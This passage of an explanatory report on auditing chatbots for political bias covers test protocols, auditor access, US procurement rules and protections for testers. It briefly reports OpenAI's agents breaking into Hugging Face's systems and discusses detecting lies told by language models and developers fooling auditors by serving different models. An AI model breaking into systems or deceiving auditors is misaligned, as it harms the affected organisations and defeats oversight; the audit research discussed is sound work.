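2. Write the request in three wordings, each with a "priest" version and an "imam" version. Show them to someone who would dislike the expected result, and change anything they find unfair.
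3. Open the public app, switch memory off and clear any custom instructions. Note the model's name, the date and the type of account.
4. Run each of the six prompts ten times, in a new chat each time, alternating between priests and imams. Keep all 60 answers, including the dull ones.
5. Replace "priest" and "imam" with "X" in the answers, along with any other words that give the religion away. Ask two people with different views on religion to sort the answers separately into refusals, half-hearted jokes and real ones. Report how often they agreed.
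6. Publish the counts for each wording, all the prompts and answers, and a few shared links. Send the company the same material before publishing and ask for its explanation.

With 30 answers on each side, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 25 percentage points. If the chatbot refuses 18 requests about imams and 12 about priests, the result is only weak evidence of a real difference. A split of 24 to 6 would almost certainly reflect a real difference for those wordings.

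This protocol can support two of the four claims someone might use a transcript to make. It can establish an occurrence, because the answers are on record, and a tendency, for these prompts in this app on this date. It can't establish a lean, because 60 answers about one kind of joke cover only one topic. Testing 20 randomly chosen topics, with three runs per side, would take 120 answers. Under the assumptions of the larger example, the margin would still be about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale, so the test would detect only a very strong lean.

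The test can't establish a cause either. The company might have written a rule about Islam, or the model might have learned caution from its reviewers' ratings, and the 60 answers would look the same in both cases. A careful headline would be "Chatbot refused jokes about imams four times as often as jokes about priests", followed by the name of the model and the date.

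## Who can carry out such an audit, and with what access?

Anyone with an account and a free day can test a complaint about a chatbot's jokes. A full worldview audit requires staff and money, and testing a claim about cause requires records that usually only the company has. The organisations that might do this work differ in their access and in the results they would prefer.

| Auditor | Interest in the result | Usual access |
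|---|---|---|
| AI company | Wants its own product to look fair | Everything, including training records and old versions |
| University | Wants publishable findings, and may get funding or free API use from AI companies | App and API |
| News organisation | Wants a good story, and may have deals with AI companies | App and API |
| Campaign group | Wants evidence for its cause | Mostly the app |
| Rating or evaluation firm | Wants customers, some of them AI companies | App and API, sometimes more under contract |
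| Government | May want answers that suit those in power | Whatever it can require of a seller |

AI companies have the most access, but they also have the most to lose from an unfavorable result. Their tests can still be informative. In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, for example, models from Google and xAI scored slightly higher than Claude, a result Anthropic would be unlikely to invent. But outsiders can't tell how many other tests a company ran and didn't publish.

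### Why an interest doesn't refute a result

The Washington Post has ties to two of the companies whose models it tested, so almost any result would have looked suspect to some readers. It has had a content partnership with OpenAI since April 2025, which lets ChatGPT summarise and link to its articles. Its owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic. ChatGPT's model came out as the most slanted of the six in the Post's test, the opposite of what a reader suspicious of the partnership might expect. But Claude did much better than ChatGPT, which a suspicious reader could attribute to the Amazon connection.

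We can't tell from either interest whether the Post's 80% figure was a good estimate. The critic on LessWrong found the problem, the 30-word limit, by rerunning the test with and without it. This worked because the critic knew the Post's instructions, and it would have worked just as well if the Post had no commercial ties.

NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sites, including to AI companies, and also publishes tests of how often chatbots repeat false claims. Bad results for the chatbots help advertise the ratings, so NewsGuard has a motive to pick claims that chatbots often get wrong. If it reported that a chatbot had repeated 30 false claims out of 100 (an invented result), readers would have good reason to ask for the full list of claims and all 100 answers. They could then judge both for themselves.

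An auditor's interest in the result matters because auditors make many choices that readers can't see, such as which questions to drop and when to stop testing. Publishing the data reveals most of these choices but not the audits that an auditor decided not to publish, so audits also need to be registered in advance. An auditor with a strong motive and a weak method can still reach a correct result, as with the Media Research Center's ranking of presidents on antisemitism.

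### What can outsiders test?

An outsider can test claims of occurrence, tendency and lean through the product, because they are about the chatbot's answers. Claims about cause are harder to test this way. If a chatbot leans left on taxes, the system prompt, the reviewers' ratings, the training text or a filter could each have produced the same answers.

To separate the effects of the system prompt and fine-tuning, an auditor has to change one at a time. Running the same questions with and without the system prompt shows its effect, and running them on the versions saved before and after fine-tuning shows what fine-tuning changed. If the earlier version already leaned left by the same amount, the reviewers' ratings probably didn't create the lean. These comparisons can identify which action caused the lean, but to learn what anyone intended, the auditor would need the reviewers' guidelines,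 internal messages and interviews with staff.

Outsiders can sometimes carry out part of such an audit. Tam compared a Llama model before and after its training on human preferences because Meta had released both versions, and xAI now publishes Grok's system prompts. For most commercial chatbots, the company does not release the older versions or the training records.

More access isn't always what an audit needs most. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's access to the model's internals, query limit and size, then measured its performance on three tasks.

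The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger auditors, while access to the model's internal calculations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Internal access helped less because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

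A slant score from mirrored pairs is also a difference between two averages of outputs, so someone measuring lean should usually ask the model more questions rather than look inside it. This is an argument by analogy, because Goyal and colleagues used small artificial models for this task, each with five input numbers, and did not test chatbots on politics.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who could see only the model's final yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Auditors who could also see its internal calculations did much better. A chatbot company could cheat similarly by recognising an auditor's account and giving it a more careful model. Outsiders have an easy defence that the experiment didn't include. They can ask through ordinary people's accounts,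 as the Princeton researchers did.

The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. Goyal and colleagues scored auditors by how likely they were to rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the model's internal layers scored 0.90, while those with only 100 transcripts and a view of one layer scored 0.92. But when auditors with full access and the most data were tested on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. So even an auditor with full access couldn't rely on a lie detector to check a chatbot's answer about whether its maker had biased it.

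### Getting inside a company

Outside investigators rarely get much access, even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days in OpenAI's offices. The researchers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A complaint about political slant is unlikely to get investigators more access than this.

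In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed standards for outside audits of the leading AI companies, with four levels of assurance. The first level matches the best current practice. At the second, which they want the most advanced companies to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

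The levels would help readers interpret a finding about the cause of a slant. If an auditor at the first level reports that nobody at the company intended one, part of the evidence is probably the company's own word. However, the proposal is about safety and security, and political slant is not listed among its four categories of risk (misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction), so someone would have to extend it.

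Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Some contributors work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. The paper rightly lists everyone's affiliation on its first page.

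### What the US government asks of sellers

A large customer can demand information that a university can't. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies how to carry out the executive order on "woke AI". Its memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-26-04, restates the order's two principles for the language models that agencies buy. Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. It also forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

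Agencies must request four things from every seller:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training process, known risks and test scores
- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to tell the seller about outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the seller's own bias tests. The memorandum gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example of such a test. It advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. Agencies should also write the requirements into contracts as conditions of payment, so they can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation.

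The optional list is useful because it includes system prompts, which are some of the evidence needed to support a claim about cause. The required list is much weaker because a seller can satisfy it without testing for political bias. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that sellers evaluate themselves and that the memorandum sets no minimum level of detail for the cards. She notes that the updated card for xAI's Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". Agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable, or before extending them. xAI's 18-month contract began in September 2025, so it could run into 2027 on the old terms.

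Hickok also complains that users' reports go to the seller, which has an obvious conflict of interest. This is only partly right, because the memorandum also directs each agency to set up its own process for staff to report offending outputs, though it doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. Like viral screenshots, such reports can alert an agency to a problem but can't show how common it is.

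### What agencies did after the deadline

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At least three big buyers issued new rules after that date.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026), a letter to its contracting officers, contains a contract clause that bars models from systematically favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. This is close to a testable claim about lean. Contractors must run bias tests on government-approved question sets, including prompt pairs where feasible. They must also recheck compliance every year and describe their system prompts if the department asks. The clause doesn't cover the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

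The phrase "any viewpoint" is the clause's weak point. Taken literally, it would stop a model from disfavouring the view that vaccines cause autism, which contradicts the clause's demand for accuracy. The contractor also keeps control of the tests. The department gets a summary on request, and the clause doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, took longer. Its June draft required models to be neutral and nonpartisan. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to the draft, and the disputed parts included its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause took effect on 19 October and mostly drops that language. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models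 answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

But the GSA kept the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. It can also suspend a model at any time. The clause requires less of contractors than the draft did, but the government can still test for ideology without having said what it counts as neutral.

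The Pentagon followed on 20 October with templates for its contracts (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Compliance with the White House's principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of what it is buying. Different offices could therefore test the same model quite differently.

### Disclosure or government tests?

The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* makes a conservative case for forcing companies to disclose more. The institute argues that Google's tuning of Gemini's pictures came to light only because the pictures were so plainly wrong, and that a similar choice about how a chatbot discusses policy would be much harder to notice. It wants Congress to make the largest developers publish their intended values, their rules for different kinds of content and the results of their neutrality tests. Consumers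 could then switch products, and courts would have better evidence. But the institute does not think the government should dictate where companies "set the ideological dial".

This is a good proposal, and people on the left could support it for the same reasons. If a company's published rules required the model to present both sides on gun control, and an outside audit found that it usually presented one, we would know that the slant was either unintended or undisclosed. The rules alone wouldn't reveal an unintended slant, so the test results matter at least as much.

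The institute's own evidence of deliberate bias is weaker. After Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025, the investor Paul Graham suggested to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company should bias its model towards "better policies". Altman replied, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". That could easily be a joke, and the institute doesn't show that OpenAI changed anything. Disclosing changes to the model would help settle such questions.

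Government testing worries people more than disclosure does. In April 2026 four civil liberties groups, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), told the GSA that ideological neutrality can't be defined or measured technically. That goes too far, because an auditor can measure lean against a stated baseline. Their stronger objection was that the GSA's first draft required neutrality while naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma. A neutrality rule that names only one side's dogma would itself fail a mirrored-pair test. The executive order had used the same example, but M-26-04 leaves it out.

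According to EPIC (2026), the June draft would have let the government test models with its own benchmarks against undefined standards, and a contractor that failed could have lost the contract and paid to remove its model. NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban* reports that the government wouldn't have had to disclose how it tested. A company in that position has a strong incentive to guess what officials want to hear and adjust its model to match, even if no official asks it to. It may also prefer not to maintain a separate model for the public, who would then get the adjusted answers too.

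Officials can use such labels loosely. NOTUS recounts that Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" after it asked the Pentagon not to use its systems for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. He ordered agencies to stop using its products. The episode makes the fear of a rigged neutrality test easier to understand, though it isn't an example of one, because the dispute wasn't about Claude's political answers.

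Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute told NOTUS that the companies "totally understand what the contract means", though he conceded that the government should look further into how to enforce neutrality. He is right that buyers are entitled to check what they buy. A benefits office shouldn't have to use a chatbot that lectures claimants about politics. The danger would be much smaller if the GSA published its questions, scoring rules and results, and had people from both parties check them. A later Democratic administration then couldn't rewrite the test without the public being able to see the change.

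The Federal Trade Commission's proposal of July 2026 reaches further than government purchasing. It relies on consumer law, which a company can't avoid by choosing not to sell to the government. Under the proposed statement, a company could be deceiving consumers if it trains a model to correct for what it believes are "historical injustices" when answering factual questions. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Missouri's demand letters raised the same problem.

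### Protecting testers and treating companies fairly

Independent testers have fewer rights than a federal buyer. The GSA's clause overrides a seller's conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. A university or newspaper has to accept the terms as they are, and chatbot companies' consumer terms commonly prohibit automated collection of answers. Someone collecting 20,000 answers through the public app could lose their account before finishing and might face legal action.

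Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors, legal protections for people who do research or audits in good faith and follow established practices. For political audits, the rules should be fixed in advance and apply equally to the company's critics and supporters. If the company could decide case by case who qualifies, it could protect friendly testers and threaten hostile ones. The protection should also cover tests through ordinary accounts, since a company that knows who is testing its model can prepare for the test.

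The company should get a fair chance to reply. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to let companies correct factual errors without giving them influence over the conclusions. The auditor could send the company the prompts, answers, dates and model names two weeks before publication, then print its response alongside the results. This would have caught Missouri's mistaken claim that Copilot had ranked Trump last. The company's reply also needs details such as the model version, which Google left out of its answer to Full Fact.

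If the company finds a real mistake, the auditor should correct the figure and leave a visible note of what changed. A company shouldn't be able to remove findings just because they are embarrassing. OpenAI's power to redact non-public information from the Hugging Face report may have protected real secrets, but readers can't check how it used that power.

Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. According to Will, federal contractors must tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs. This rule depends on regular testing, because a company can report an increase only if it has looked for one.

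Outside auditors can't count on such notices. They can run a small, fixed set of prompts every week and repeat the full audit when the scores shift or the company releases a new model. Until they repeat the full audit, anyone who quotes the old result should include its date and the model's version number.
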